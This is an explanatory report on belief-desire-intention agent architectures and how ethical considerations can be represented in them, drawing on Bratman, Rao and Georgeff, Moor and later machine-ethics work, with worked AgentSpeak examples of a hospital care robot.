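# Belief-Desire-Intention Agents and Explicit Ethical Deliberation

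## What is the belief-desire-intention model, and what counts as explicit ethical deliberation?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is an account of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do rather than what is true. It describes an agent by its beliefs (what it takes to be true), its desires (what it wants) and its intentions (what it has committed itself to doing). The American philosopher Michael Bratman developed the model in the 1980s as a theory of human planning. Computer scientists adopted it almost at once to write software agents, which are programs that sense their surroundings, choose actions and carry them out. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that uphold ethical norms, later turned to BDI programs because programmers can write ethical considerations into them in a form that people can read and check.

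An errand can illustrate the difference between beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman wants to read a certain book today. She believes that the library has a copy and that a bookshop near her lecture hall sells it. She would like to save both money and time. These beliefs and desires don't settle how she will get the book. When she decides to buy it on her way back from the lecture, she forms an intention, although she has not yet thought about which route to take or how to pay. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses a similar errand to show how a decision changes the reasoning that follows it.

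### Why Bratman treats intention as a separate attitude

On an older view in philosophy, the desire-belief model, the woman's intention is just some combination of the desires and beliefs she already had. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, set out a rival "planning theory" in which intentions are elements of partial plans and have functions that desires and beliefs lack.

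One job of an intention is to settle what to do. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that people sometimes choose between options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. If a woman finds going to the shop and going to the library equally attractive, she can't decide by weighing them further. She can still settle on the shop and then plan the rest of her day around it.

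Once an agent intends to do something, she also rules out options that conflict with it. A person can have conflicting desires without being at fault. Bratman can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. Intending both would be irrational, because intentions are meant to fit together into a plan that the agent could carry out. He calls this demand strong consistency. Roughly, it must be possible for all of an agent's plans to succeed together in a world where the agent's beliefs are true. A woman who intends to pay for a book in cash cannot consistently plan to spend all her cash at lunch. If she has left the method of payment open, she can plan to do so, since she could pay for the book with a card.

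Her plan can stay partly open, but it must include a route and a means of payment by the time she needs them, a requirement Bratman calls means-end coherence. Her intention therefore leaves her with specific problems to solve, and she weighs speed against cost only among solutions that fit her other plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman says that intentions supply "framework reasons", which determine which options are relevant and admissible but do not count in favour of an act in the basic way that a desire does. Deciding to do something bad therefore does not give someone a new reason of that basic kind to do it.

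Finally, intentions resist reconsideration, and this is the role Bratman spends most effort on. Donald Davidson, a leading philosopher of action, had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given present beliefs. If an intention were only that, any relevant change of belief would reopen the question. Bratman agrees that some changes do, since a person who learns that the planned act is impossible must think again. Other changes, such as finding one more reason for the plan, don't require reconsideration. Harder cases fall in between, as when someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and discovers at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering takes time and may disrupt other arrangements that depend on the evening. People mostly leave the matter to habit, and Bratman judges the habit by its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction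 of the person's rational desires. If the habit is reasonable, so is sticking to the plan on this occasion. A person can therefore reasonably act on an intention that she would have dropped, also reasonably, had she reconsidered.

Philosophers still dispute whether intention must be a separate attitude to play these roles. Defenders of the desire-belief model reply that a suitable cluster of desires and beliefs could also control conduct, persist over time and feed into later reasoning. Bratman described his 1984 argument against reducing intention to desires and beliefs as indirect, in that he was showing what a theory of intention looks like without the reduction. The dispute matters less for software, because a programmer can give a program a separate store of intentions whatever is true of human minds.

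In the same 1984 article, Bratman argues that a person can do something intentionally without having intended that very thing. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but trying for both is sensible because each is difficult and hitting either brings a reward. Suppose he hits the first target through skill. He hit it intentionally. But if he *intended* to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the other, and those intentions are jointly inconsistent with his beliefs. That would make him irrational, which he was not. The argument matters for anyone who wants to infer an agent's ethics from its intentions, because a list of those intentions may omit things the agent does on purpose, as well as harm it merely foresees.

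### A design for agents with limited time to think

Bratman worked with David Israel and Martha Pollack, two researchers at SRI International in California, on a computing problem. AI planning programs of the time searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, and most were designed on the assumption that the world would not change during the search. Decision theory offered a way to compare options, but it took the list of options as given and did not account for the time needed to compare them. A real agent has to both find possible actions and choose among them while its surroundings change. Bratman and his colleagues proposed using the plans an agent has already adopted to limit how much further reasoning it must do.

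Their design stores beliefs, desires and adopted plans separately, along with a plan library of recipes that the agent knows but has not necessarily adopted. A "means-end reasoner" proposes ways to fill in an incomplete plan, such as going to a shop or a library for a person who intends to read a book. An "opportunity analyzer" proposes further options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter then compares every proposal with the existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs competing options and adopts one as a new intention. The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so the design allows a crude one, such as a check on whether two activities overlap in time and place. Such a filter will sometimes wrongly admit or block an option.

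An agent that never considered options incompatible with its intentions would be dangerously rigid. The design therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an incompatible option and reviews its existing intention. Bratman and colleagues call the agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override and bold when it does not. They illustrate this with an imaginary repair robot, Rosie, which arrives at a faulty terminal intending to replace the picture tube.

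| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is simply off | Yes | Turning it up is far cheaper than a new tube; caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but working that out cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie keeps the original plan; the deliberation gained nothing |
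| A spare tube of a worse type | No | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Rosie misses a gain worth having |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would displace important work | No | Boldness pays |

No override setting gives the right result in every row. If a robot reconsiders its plans less often, it wastes less effort on deliberation but misses more opportunities. The design is a high-level specification, supported by scenarios like these rather than by experiments.

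They do not discuss ethics, but their design affects it. An option that fails the filter and triggers no override never reaches deliberation. If an agent consults its ethical principles only when it deliberates, it can miss a chance to prevent harm because acting on it would conflict with its current task. Whoever decides what triggers the override is therefore making some of the agent's ethical choices in advance.

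### A theory, a family of logics and a family of programs

"BDI" now covers quite different kinds of work. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, distinguish philosophical, logical and implementation perspectives. The philosophy is Bratman's, and it makes claims about what people's intentions do and when it is rational to keep them.

The logics give the three attitudes exact truth conditions. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built the best-known of them. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013), which dates from 1991, models each possible world as a tree with one past and many branching futures, where the branches are the agent's choices. At any moment, one set of worlds is accessible to the agent as those it believes possible, another as those it desires to bring about, and a third as those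 it has committed itself to achieving. INTEND(φ) is true in a world *w* at time *t* if and only if φ is true at *t* in every world that is intention-accessible from *w* at *t*. BEL and GOAL work the same way with their own sets of worlds.

Rao and Georgeff give the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, who may defend his seat, run for the Senate or retire. Retirement is a branch in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds, because he does not take it seriously. Among the remaining branches, he assigns a payoff of 300 to winning a Senate seat, 200 to keeping his House seat and 100 to losing the Senate race. Deliberation keeps the branches with the best expected payoff, and these make up his intention worlds. Moving from belief to goal to intention thus removes branches. Under a condition that Rao and Georgeff call strong realism, an agent that intends an option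 also has it as a goal and believes that the option is available.

BDI programs represent beliefs, goals and intentions as data structures. They usually store goals, which are desires the agent has chosen to pursue, and most use plans that a programmer wrote in advance. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, picks a plan and carries out a step of it. The dates do not fit neatly with the history given by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, in which the philosophy came first, the logics next and the programs last. According to the philosopher John Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, the first BDI architecture to be implemented was PRS, the Procedural Reasoning System, which he dates to 1987. Bratman and colleagues were already citing PRS in 1988 as a system that acted on partial plans.

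The distinction matters because results do not carry over automatically. A theorem in a BDI logic holds of a program only if the program satisfies the logic's conditions. A program that discarded its intentions at every cycle could still be called a BDI program, but it would lack the stability that Bratman thought essential to intention.

### Implicit, explicit and full ethical agents

None of this makes an agent ethical. Most writers take their terms for ethical agents from the philosopher James Moor. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), Moor sorted machines into four classes, which he restated for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). The weakest class, ethical impact agents, includes any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences, even a watch that helps its owner be on time.

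An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit device warns the pilot when the ground is near. Neither reasons about right and wrong. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethically relevant information in varied situations, applies general principles to it, and finds a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. Moor describes such an agent as acting *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it. A full ethical agent also makes these judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts about things) and free will. His standard example is a normal adult human. Moor recommends that research focus on explicit agents because they are sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

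The line between implicit and explicit ethical agency is harder to draw than Moor's examples suggest. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's criterion depends on a machine's internal reasoning, which an outsider often cannot inspect. They also doubt that implementing an ethical theory is enough. A machine that receives a table of numbers and picks the outcome with the highest total is no more a utilitarian than a pocket calculator is. They propose a definition from an observer's position instead. An agent is explicitly ethical in a given choice if the best available predictive theory of its behaviour identifies some actions as ethical, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those. They have liability in mind. When a machine with such a guarantee does harm, it is defective, like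 a toaster that electrocutes its user, and product law applies. When a machine has to interpret an open-ended norm for itself, the law needs something closer to a standard of due care.

The two criteria classify the same program differently. ETHAN, a BDI-style system, chooses among emergency plans by the seriousness of the ethical concern each would violate, and its developers have formally verified its choices. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues cite that work as an example of implicit agency, while Dennis and Slavkovik's *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018) lists ETHAN among explicitly ethical systems. Marija Slavkovik co-wrote both papers, which appeared in the same year.

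Moor's criterion seems better for BDI programs. Many systems are hard to inspect, but a person can usually read a BDI program's beliefs, goals and plans. If unpredictability were required, an agent would also stop counting as an explicit ethical agent once someone proved that it always follows its principles. That would be awkward, because we think a person still makes moral judgements when we can rely on their honesty.

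### Four tests

Moor's description is still too loose to apply to a particular program, so this report uses the four tests below as a working standard for judging the systems discussed later. The tests draw on Moor and on Bremner and colleagues, but none of these writers proposes them as a set.

1. Ethical considerations have their own representation, apart from the task. The cash machine fails, because its withdrawal limit is just part of how it dispenses money. So does a program with a single score in which nobody can tell safety from speed.
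2. They affect the choice. If someone changed the ethical considerations and left everything else alone, the agent would choose differently in at least some situations. A list of principles that no plan consults fails.
3. When considerations conflict, the agent settles the conflict by reasons it can state. A fixed order of priority is enough if the agent can cite it, though it is a thin kind of reason. A coin toss is not enough.
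4. The agent's explanation cites what produced the choice. A plausible story composed afterwards does not pass, even if every sentence in it is true.

The last test addresses a weakness in Moor's proposal for evaluating robots. He suggests asking a robot to justify its decisions and treating persuasive justifications as evidence of competence. But a machine could produce a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with how it made the decision. Bremner and colleagues ask for a record of the reasoning itself, which a person can inspect afterward.

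All four tests concern what information an agent holds and how that information leads to action, so an agent could pass them without any experience of what it was doing. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe belief, desire and intention as the information, motivational and deliberative states of a system, and none of those terms implies awareness. Moor gives the example of chess programs, which lack consciousness and play well because they have the right information and process it well. He also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it can be useful to predict a complex machine's behavior *as if* it had beliefs and desires, without supposing that it really has them.

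Moral responsibility is a separate question. Moor allows that we could hold an explicit ethical agent causally responsible for what it did and then repair or reprogram it, which is not what we do with people we blame. Bremner and colleagues disclaim full moral agency for their robots. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. One can accept that and still use the tests, because they concern how a choice was made and leave open who should answer for it. They also don't assess whether the agent's principles are good, so a program that consistently applied cruel principles and reported them honestly would pass.

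## How does a BDI program choose what to do?

A BDI program chooses what to do by repeating a cycle in which it updates its beliefs, picks a ready-made plan and carries out a step. An ethical consideration can affect the program's choice only if some part of that cycle uses it.

### From the Procedural Reasoning System to Jason

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced PRS. One early application diagnosed faults in the space shuttle's thrusters, using procedures that mission controllers had written.

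Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain in *BDI Agents* why a practical BDI program does not choose its actions by proving theorems in a BDI logic. A proof could take an unlimited amount of time, and the world would change in the meantime. Their practical version stores only plain facts about the present, without "either-or" or "if-then" statements. It takes its options from ready-made plans, and it keeps each intention as a stack of plans with the latest subplan on top. Plans were also faster to edit than the FORTRAN rules that developers of an air-combat simulator had used for pilots' reasoning. The time they needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day.

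In 1996 Rao reduced PRS to its essentials in AgentSpeak(L), an abstract programming language with exact rules for how a program runs. Many programmers now use it through Jason, a Java-based interpreter for an extended version of the language. According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, the basic components and the cycle have changed little throughout the history of BDI research, so Jason can represent most related systems here.

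### The parts of a plan

*Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan format that these languages share. A plan's trigger is the event that makes the plan worth considering, such as a new goal or a change of belief. Its context condition must be true according to the agent's beliefs before the plan may start. Its body is a sequence of actions and subgoals.

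Suppose a care robot on a hospital ward is carrying tablets for a patient, Mr Hale. It has three plans, labelled A, B and C for convenience:

```
A:  +!deliver(Med, P) : awake(P) & room(P, R)
        <- !reach(R); offer(Med, P).

B:  +!deliver(Med, P) : on_duty(N)
        <- page(N); hand_over(Med, N).

C:  +!reach(R) : not blocked(corridor)
        <- drive(corridor); enter(R).
```

A plan begins with its trigger, where "+!" marks the arrival of a new goal. The context condition is between the colon and the arrow, and the body follows the arrow. Capitalised words are blanks that the interpreter fills in, so P becomes Mr Hale and R becomes his room. Inside a body, "!" marks a subgoal, for which the program must find another plan, and the other items are actions. Plan A applies when the goal is to deliver a medicine to someone who is awake and whose room is known. The program reaches the room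 and offers the medicine. In Plan B, it pages a nurse and gives her the medicine.

A goal-plan tree shows how these plans fit together. Airiau, in *BDI programming*, draws it with two kinds of branching. Under a goal, the branches are alternatives, and one successful plan is enough. Under a plan, the branches are subgoals, and the agent needs all of them. For the robot, the tree looks like this:

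- Goal: deliver the tablets to Mr Hale
  - *either* plan A: reach his room, then offer him the tablets
    - Subgoal: reach his room
      - plan C: drive along the corridor, then enter
  - *or* plan B: page the nurse, then hand her the tablets

### One delivery, cycle by cycle

At the start of each cycle, the program compares its sensor data with its stored beliefs, adds what is new and removes what it no longer perceives. Each change creates an event, as do messages, new goals and the subgoals in running plans.

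The program then picks one event. It collects the relevant plans, whose triggers match the event, and keeps the applicable ones, whose context conditions hold. It selects one of these and adopts it as an intention. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new stack. If it came from a subgoal, the plan goes on top of the stack that needed it. An agent can have several stacks at once, so the program selects one and executes a step of it. In Jason's default mode, an agent starts its next cycle as soon as it finishes the current one.

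When the robot receives its goal, it believes that Mr Hale is awake in room 4 and that a nurse, Kim, is on duty.

| Cycle | Change in beliefs | Event | What the program does | Intention stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | New goal: deliver the tablets to Mr Hale | A and B both apply. It selects A and posts the subgoal "reach room 4" | A: waiting to reach room 4, then offer the tablets |
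| 2 | None | Subgoal: reach room 4 | Only C is relevant, and it applies. The robot starts driving | C: enter room 4. A: offer the tablets |
| 3 | A bed blocks the corridor | Driving fails | C fails and "reach room 4" has no other plan, so A fails as well. B still applies and replaces A | B: page Kim, hand over the tablets |
| 4 | None | None | The robot pages Kim | B: hand over the tablets |
| 5 | Kim has arrived | New belief, with no matching plan | The robot hands over the tablets | Empty |

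The third row follows Airiau's account of failure recovery, in which an agent whose plan fails tries another plan for the same goal. The Jason interpreter leaves more of the recovery to the programmer, who can write failure plans that a goal's failure triggers. When a step fails, Jason searches the intention stack for a goal that has a failure plan. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in *Multiagent Systems*, trace an example in which the failure plan finishes and the intention then continues as if the agent had achieved the failed goal.

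That rule can produce odd behaviour. Suppose the programmer gives "reach" a failure plan that only announces that the corridor is blocked. The program then moves on to the next step of plan A and offers Mr Hale his tablets, even though the robot is still in the corridor and he isn't there. If no goal in the stack has a failure plan, the interpreter may discard the whole intention, and the robot stops trying to deliver the tablets. Either mistake could harm a patient, even though the plans contain nothing that looks like an ethical decision.

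### How firmly does the agent hold to its intentions?

A failed action forces the program to respond, but most news is less decisive. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), the agent's response to news depends on its commitment strategy, a rule for when it may drop an intention. All their strategies start from an agent that intends some outcome φ to come about eventually. The agent keeps that intention *until* a certain condition holds:

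- Blind commitment: BEL(φ). The agent believes that φ has come about.
- Single-minded commitment: BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ). The agent believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is possible.
- Open-minded commitment: BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ). The agent believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal.

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and "optional" means "on at least one branch of the future". In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff described a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. This follows from the 1991 axioms, because strong realism ties an intention to the belief that its outcome is possible. A blindly committed agent cannot drop its intention before it believes it has succeeded, so it cannot come to believe that success is impossible.

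The strategies separate clearly if the robot gets news on its way to room 4:

| News | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can now deliver the tablets | Rejects the news and carries on | Drops the intention | Drops the intention |
| A doctor cancels the order | Carries on | Carries on, since delivery is still possible | Drops the intention if it gives up the goal |
| Mr Hale is allergic to the tablets | Carries on | Carries on, since delivery is still possible | Drops the intention only if the news makes it give up the goal |

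The last row matters most for ethics. Learning that an act would do harm does not make the act impossible, so a single-minded agent can learn of the allergy and still deliver the tablets. Open-minded commitment allows a better response but does not produce one by itself, because something else in the program has to connect the belief about the allergy to the goal of delivering the tablets.

Rao and Georgeff also proved what each strategy achieves. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes φ, and another axiom rules out keeping an intention forever, so the agent must eventually believe φ. The theorem guarantees that φ is true only if the agent's beliefs are true, a condition that Rao and Georgeff admit real agents often cannot meet. A robot with a faulty tray sensor could satisfy the theorem by believing it had delivered the tablets when nobody had received them. For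 single-minded agents, the result also requires the agent to keep believing the outcome is possible until it believes it has succeeded, which depends partly on events outside its control.

Air traffic control is one case where single-minded commitment makes sense. OASIS, a system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, had a sequencing agent that worked out the landing order and arrival times. It kept to a schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. An agent following standard decision theory would recalculate the whole sequence whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still meet its slot. Rao and Georgeff left the choice of commitment strategy to the user. They also allowed mixtures, such as an agent that freely changes its ends but does not reconsider the means it has chosen.

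### Where ethical considerations could enter

Ethical considerations can enter as early as belief update, because the program can respond only to facts that it represents. If the robot cannot register that a patient is in distress, none of its plans can respond. Even if it can, the program handles only one event per cycle, so a cry for help may wait behind a routine battery reading unless the programmer has given the cry priority.

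The next opportunity comes when the agent adopts a goal. Other agents and people can send a BDI program goals, and a plain AgentSpeak program treats a visitor's request for sedatives like any other event. A programmer could have the program first check who sent the request and whether it is permissible. The programmer could also give the robot ethical goals of its own, such as keeping the nurse informed.

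Context conditions are the easiest place to put an ethical restriction. Adding "not allergic(P, Med)" to plans A and B protects Mr Hale only if the robot can derive his allergy from its beliefs, because "not" in Jason means only that the program cannot derive the statement. If nobody has told the robot about the allergy, the condition holds and the robot delivers the tablets. It would be safer to require a positive belief, for instance that a pharmacist has checked this medicine for this patient. Nothing marks the restriction as ethical among ordinary conditions such as "awake(P)", so the robot is more like Moor's cash machine than an explicit ethical agent.

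If several plans pass their context conditions, the program has to select one. Rao and Georgeff's imaginary politician Phil compared expected payoffs before he formed an intention. By default, Jason takes the first applicable plan in the program without comparing it to the others. Programmers can replace this selection function, and some researchers do so to rank plans by values. They have to supply extra information because a standard plan lists the agent's actions but not their consequences.

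In Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic, an agent can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that pain always comes with it, without intending the pain. They wanted this result because people don't normally intend every side effect they foresee. But a selection function based only on what each plan is meant to achieve would not account for the pain.

An agent may also need to reconsider after it has started. Programs usually test a context condition only when they select a plan, so a report of the allergy that arrives while the robot is driving won't stop plan A. The programmer can add a plan triggered by the new belief. Jason's *Class fail_goal* documents a built-in action that such a plan could use to abort the agent's attempts at a goal as if a plan for it had failed. The programmer must then check what the failure plan does. If the failure plan for delivery is to find another route, the robot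 will still bring Mr Hale the wrong tablets.

### The limits of plans written in advance

The methods described so far choose among existing plans. A standard BDI program does not plan from first principles, as Airiau puts it, so it cannot invent a course of action that its programmer left out. The programmer therefore makes some choices before the program runs. The OASIS aircraft agents could have met their arrival times in many ways, for example by flying low at full speed, but their plans offered only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so the agents could not weigh fuel against noise or safety.

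In *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, Léveillé (2025) calls writing the plans tedious and highly error-prone, and warns that a single mistake may cause undesirable behaviour that is hard to debug.

Bordini and colleagues object to the way programmers usually write reactive plans, which respond to a change of belief instead of a goal. Their example is a plan that makes tea when the agent is thirsty. The plan's purpose exists only in the designer's mind, so the running program has an intention with no goal. This is a problem if we want the agent to give its reasons. A robot that leaves a patient to recharge could report that its battery was low, but not what it was recharging for. They propose that every plan should serve a stated goal and contain the reactions that belong to it, and they extended Jason and another platform,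 ASTRA, to work this way.

Most standard programs also lack lookahead, the ability to work out where a choice leads before making it. The care robot lost only time when plan A failed. Now suppose that plan A begins by opening the sealed packet, Kim isn't allowed to accept an opened one, and the bed has been in the corridor from the start. The program still selects plan A, because A's context condition doesn't mention the corridor. The robot opens the packet, finds no applicable plan for reaching the room, and turns to plan B, but Kim must now refuse the packet. The robot knew about the bed from the start, but nothing in the cycle made it use that belief before opening the packet. *A BDI agent programming language with failure handling, declarative goals, and planning* argues that in many circumstances lookahead is desirable or even mandatory, to ensure that goals are achievable and to avoid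 undesired situations.

One remedy is hierarchical task network planning, which breaks a task into subtasks until only actions remain. Léveillé describes a system by Sardiña and colleagues that uses this method to expand a plan into its subplans in advance. A robot that did this would find that plan A cannot succeed and would choose plan B while the packet was still sealed. Other researchers have the agent build new plans while it runs, often by recombining parts of plans that people wrote.

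Léveillé's own tool, ATLantis, generates plans before the agents run, which avoids heavy computation while they are acting. It uses a logic that can express what a group of agents can bring about regardless of what the others do. The tool uses a model checker to look for a strategy for every combination of things the agents might be uncertain of, then turns the results into AgentSpeak plans. Léveillé demonstrated it on a small grid game in which two agents, unsure of their positions, must meet at a treasure and mine it together. The generated plans succeeded, but one small game is little evidence of how the tool would perform in a busy hospital ward.

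Adding a planner changes the ethical problem as well as the agent's abilities. A planner can avoid a harmful outcome before the agent takes any irreversible step, provided that its model includes the harm and marks it as something to avoid. If the model omits the harm, the planner may find an efficient but harmful plan that no programmer would have written. Ethical restrictions in hand-written context conditions also don't automatically apply to new plans. If a planner assembles a delivery from single actions and its model doesn't include the pharmacist's check, the resulting plan can skip it.

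## Can a belief, a desire or an intention carry ethical content?

A planner can skip the pharmacist's check because the check exists only as a line in particular plans. The care robot has no belief that skipping it is wrong, no desire for its patients to be safe, and no intention to hand over only checked medicines. Any of these attitudes could carry the missing ethical content, but each would affect the robot's actions differently.

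### Beliefs and direction of fit

Philosophers often separate beliefs from desires and intentions by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If "butter" is in both the list and the notes but the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his notes and the man should correct what is in his basket. A belief is like the detective's notes, since it ought to match the world. Desires and intentions are like the shopping list, since the agent tries to make the world match them. In *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, a talk on a four-attitude agent design, the logician Jan Broersen (2020) gives obligations the same direction of fit as desires and intentions.

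Direction of fit affects what an agent should do when two attitudes conflict. Broersen gives the example of two groups of economists, one predicting inflation and the other deflation, either of which would probably cause a downturn. At most one group is right, so each prediction casts doubt on the other, and the agent doesn't seem entitled to conclude that a downturn is coming. Conflicting desires don't cast doubt on each other in this way. A student who wants to study in Amsterdam and also wants to study in Utrecht can conclude that finding a room will be hard, because housing is scarce in both cities.

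An ethical conflict between beliefs differs from one between desires. Suppose a care robot has stored "it is wrong to tell Mr Hale's family his diagnosis" and "it is wrong to keep it from them". If these are beliefs about what to do all things considered, the conflict suggests that one of the robot's sources is mistaken. If the robot instead wants to protect his privacy and wants to keep his family informed, neither desire is an error, but the robot has to choose between them and leave one unsatisfied.

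Philosophers disagree about whether a belief about right and wrong can move an agent by itself. David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On the Humean view, a nurse who learns that some tablets would make a patient ill withholds them only because she also wants him to stay well. Moral judgement is the standard difficulty for this view. Someone who sincerely concludes that it would be wrong to lie to a patient normally feels some pull against lying, apparently without needing a further desire to avoid wrongdoing. If her conclusion is a belief, then some beliefs motivate people on their own. Humeans can reply that the conclusion expresses an attitude such as disapproval, not a belief. Or they can accept that it is a belief and say that the pull comes from a desire to do right, which most people have and a cynic may lack.

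In a BDI program, the programmer settles the matter. Suppose Mr Hale refuses his tablets, and the robot has this belief and this plan:

```
wrong(lying).

+!persuade(P) : refuses(P)
        <- say(P, "These are only sweets").
```

The robot lies despite believing that lying is wrong, because nothing connects that belief to the plan. If the programmer adds "& not wrong(lying)" to the context condition, the belief blocks the plan. A more general solution is a selection rule that discards every plan containing an act the agent believes to be wrong. With that rule, the program behaves as the Humean's opponents think people do, because adding a moral belief is enough to change its choice. Without the rule, it behaves like the cynic. Neither program is evidence about human motivation, but the example shows that anyone who finds a moral statement in a belief base also has to check which plans or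 rules use it.

### Moral goals and the risk of trading them away

Since desires already move the agent, a programmer might instead give the robot the goal that nobody gets hurt. This content suits a desire better than an intention. The psychologists Malle and Knobe (2001) point out that people can desire many kinds of things but intend only their own actions. A person can want a lot of money, for example, but cannot intend it. Whether anybody gets hurt on a ward depends on many people, so a robot can want nobody to get hurt, but in this strict sense it can intend only its own part, such as braking when someone steps out. BDI logics are less strict and let an agent intend an outcome.

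The goal that nobody is hurt should be a maintenance goal, which a BDI program keeps and acts on whenever something threatens it. If it is an ordinary goal to achieve, the program may count it as achieved and drop it when nobody is hurt at the moment. A goal about the final state would also allow a plan that injures someone and treats the injury before it finishes. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, judge plans by their final states and accept this consequence. A modeller who objects can add a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true afterwards.

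Even then, "nobody gets hurt" is ambiguous when somebody will get hurt whatever the agent does. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which sends it down a side track where it will kill one. Lindner and his co-authors formalise several principles that could each be a reading of the goal, and the readings disagree:

| Reading of the goal | Pull the lever | Do nothing |
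|---|---|---|
| Reach the best total outcome | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Cause no harm | Allowed only if it harms nobody, so forbidden here | Allowed |
| Leave no harm that another plan would have prevented | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Treating harm avoidance as one goal among others also lets the agent sacrifice it for other goals. Suppose an injury scores −100 and each punctual delivery scores +1. Then 101 punctual deliveries outweigh one injury. A larger penalty only raises the number of deliveries needed. The programmer could instead give safety priority over every other goal, but a moving robot always has some small chance of knocking into someone, so this robot would never move.

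A third option is to treat "do not injure anyone" as a limit on how the agent may pursue any of its goals. The limit forbids injuring one person to prevent two other injuries, which would serve a goal of minimising injuries. It can also be too rigid, since nurses are right to take blood even though it bruises patients. Some weighing therefore seems unavoidable, but combining harms and benefits into a single score hides which harms the programmer has accepted for which benefits.

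### Policies about what counts as a reason

Intentions can also carry ethical content. Bratman counts policies, such as a driver's policy of always fastening her seat belt, as general intentions. In work after his 1987 book, he turned to policies about which considerations to count as reasons when deciding what to do, and how much weight to give them.

A manager may resent an employee and want to see him fail. She can't get rid of the desire by deciding to, but she can adopt a policy of not treating it as a reason when she decides on promotions. Bratman thinks that such policies help explain how a person governs herself. A passing desire is just one influence on her, whereas a policy organises her thinking over months or years and, like other intentions, resists casual reconsideration.

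A programmer could give the care robot policies of this sort. It might ignore how friendly patients are when deciding whom to visit first, or treat the lack of a pharmacist's check as a decisive reason against any plan that hands over a medicine. Both policies belong in the part of the program that compares plans. If the robot compares newly generated plans in the same way, the policy on medicines also applies to plans that no programmer wrote. A context condition in a hand-written plan could not apply to those.

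Such a policy determines what the agent *treats* as a reason, which can differ from what is actually a reason. A manager could just as firmly adopt a policy of ignoring every complaint from junior staff.

### Double effect and the two bombers

Some philosophers think that the moral standing of an act depends partly on what the agent intends by it. The best-known version of this idea is the doctrine of double effect, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) traces to Catholic theology. Under this doctrine, an act with both good and bad effects is permissible if it isn't wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is great enough to justify the bad.

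In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman examines two cases from this debate. Terror Bomber plans to kill children in an enemy school to break the population's morale and end the war. Strategic Bomber plans to end the war by destroying a munitions factory next to the school, and he knows that the explosion will kill the children. To find out whether both men *intend* the deaths they expect, Bratman checks whether those deaths play the roles in planning that he assigns to intentions.

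| Role of an intention | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| It sets a problem to solve | He must work out how to kill the children, for instance when the school is full | He must only work out how to destroy the factory |
| It rules out conflicting options | He rejects a useful troop movement because it would alarm the enemy into evacuating the school | He has no such reason to reject the troop movement |
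| It guides what he does | If the children move, he changes his target | If the children move, he still bombs the factory |

Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths, while Strategic Bomber intends to destroy the factory and only expects the deaths. This difference does not excuse Strategic Bomber, who ought to consider the deaths before he decides. Bratman argues that weighing the deaths in deliberation doesn't make them intended, even if we say that Strategic Bomber chose a package containing both the ruined factory and the dead children. After the decision, Strategic Bomber does nothing to make sure that the children die.

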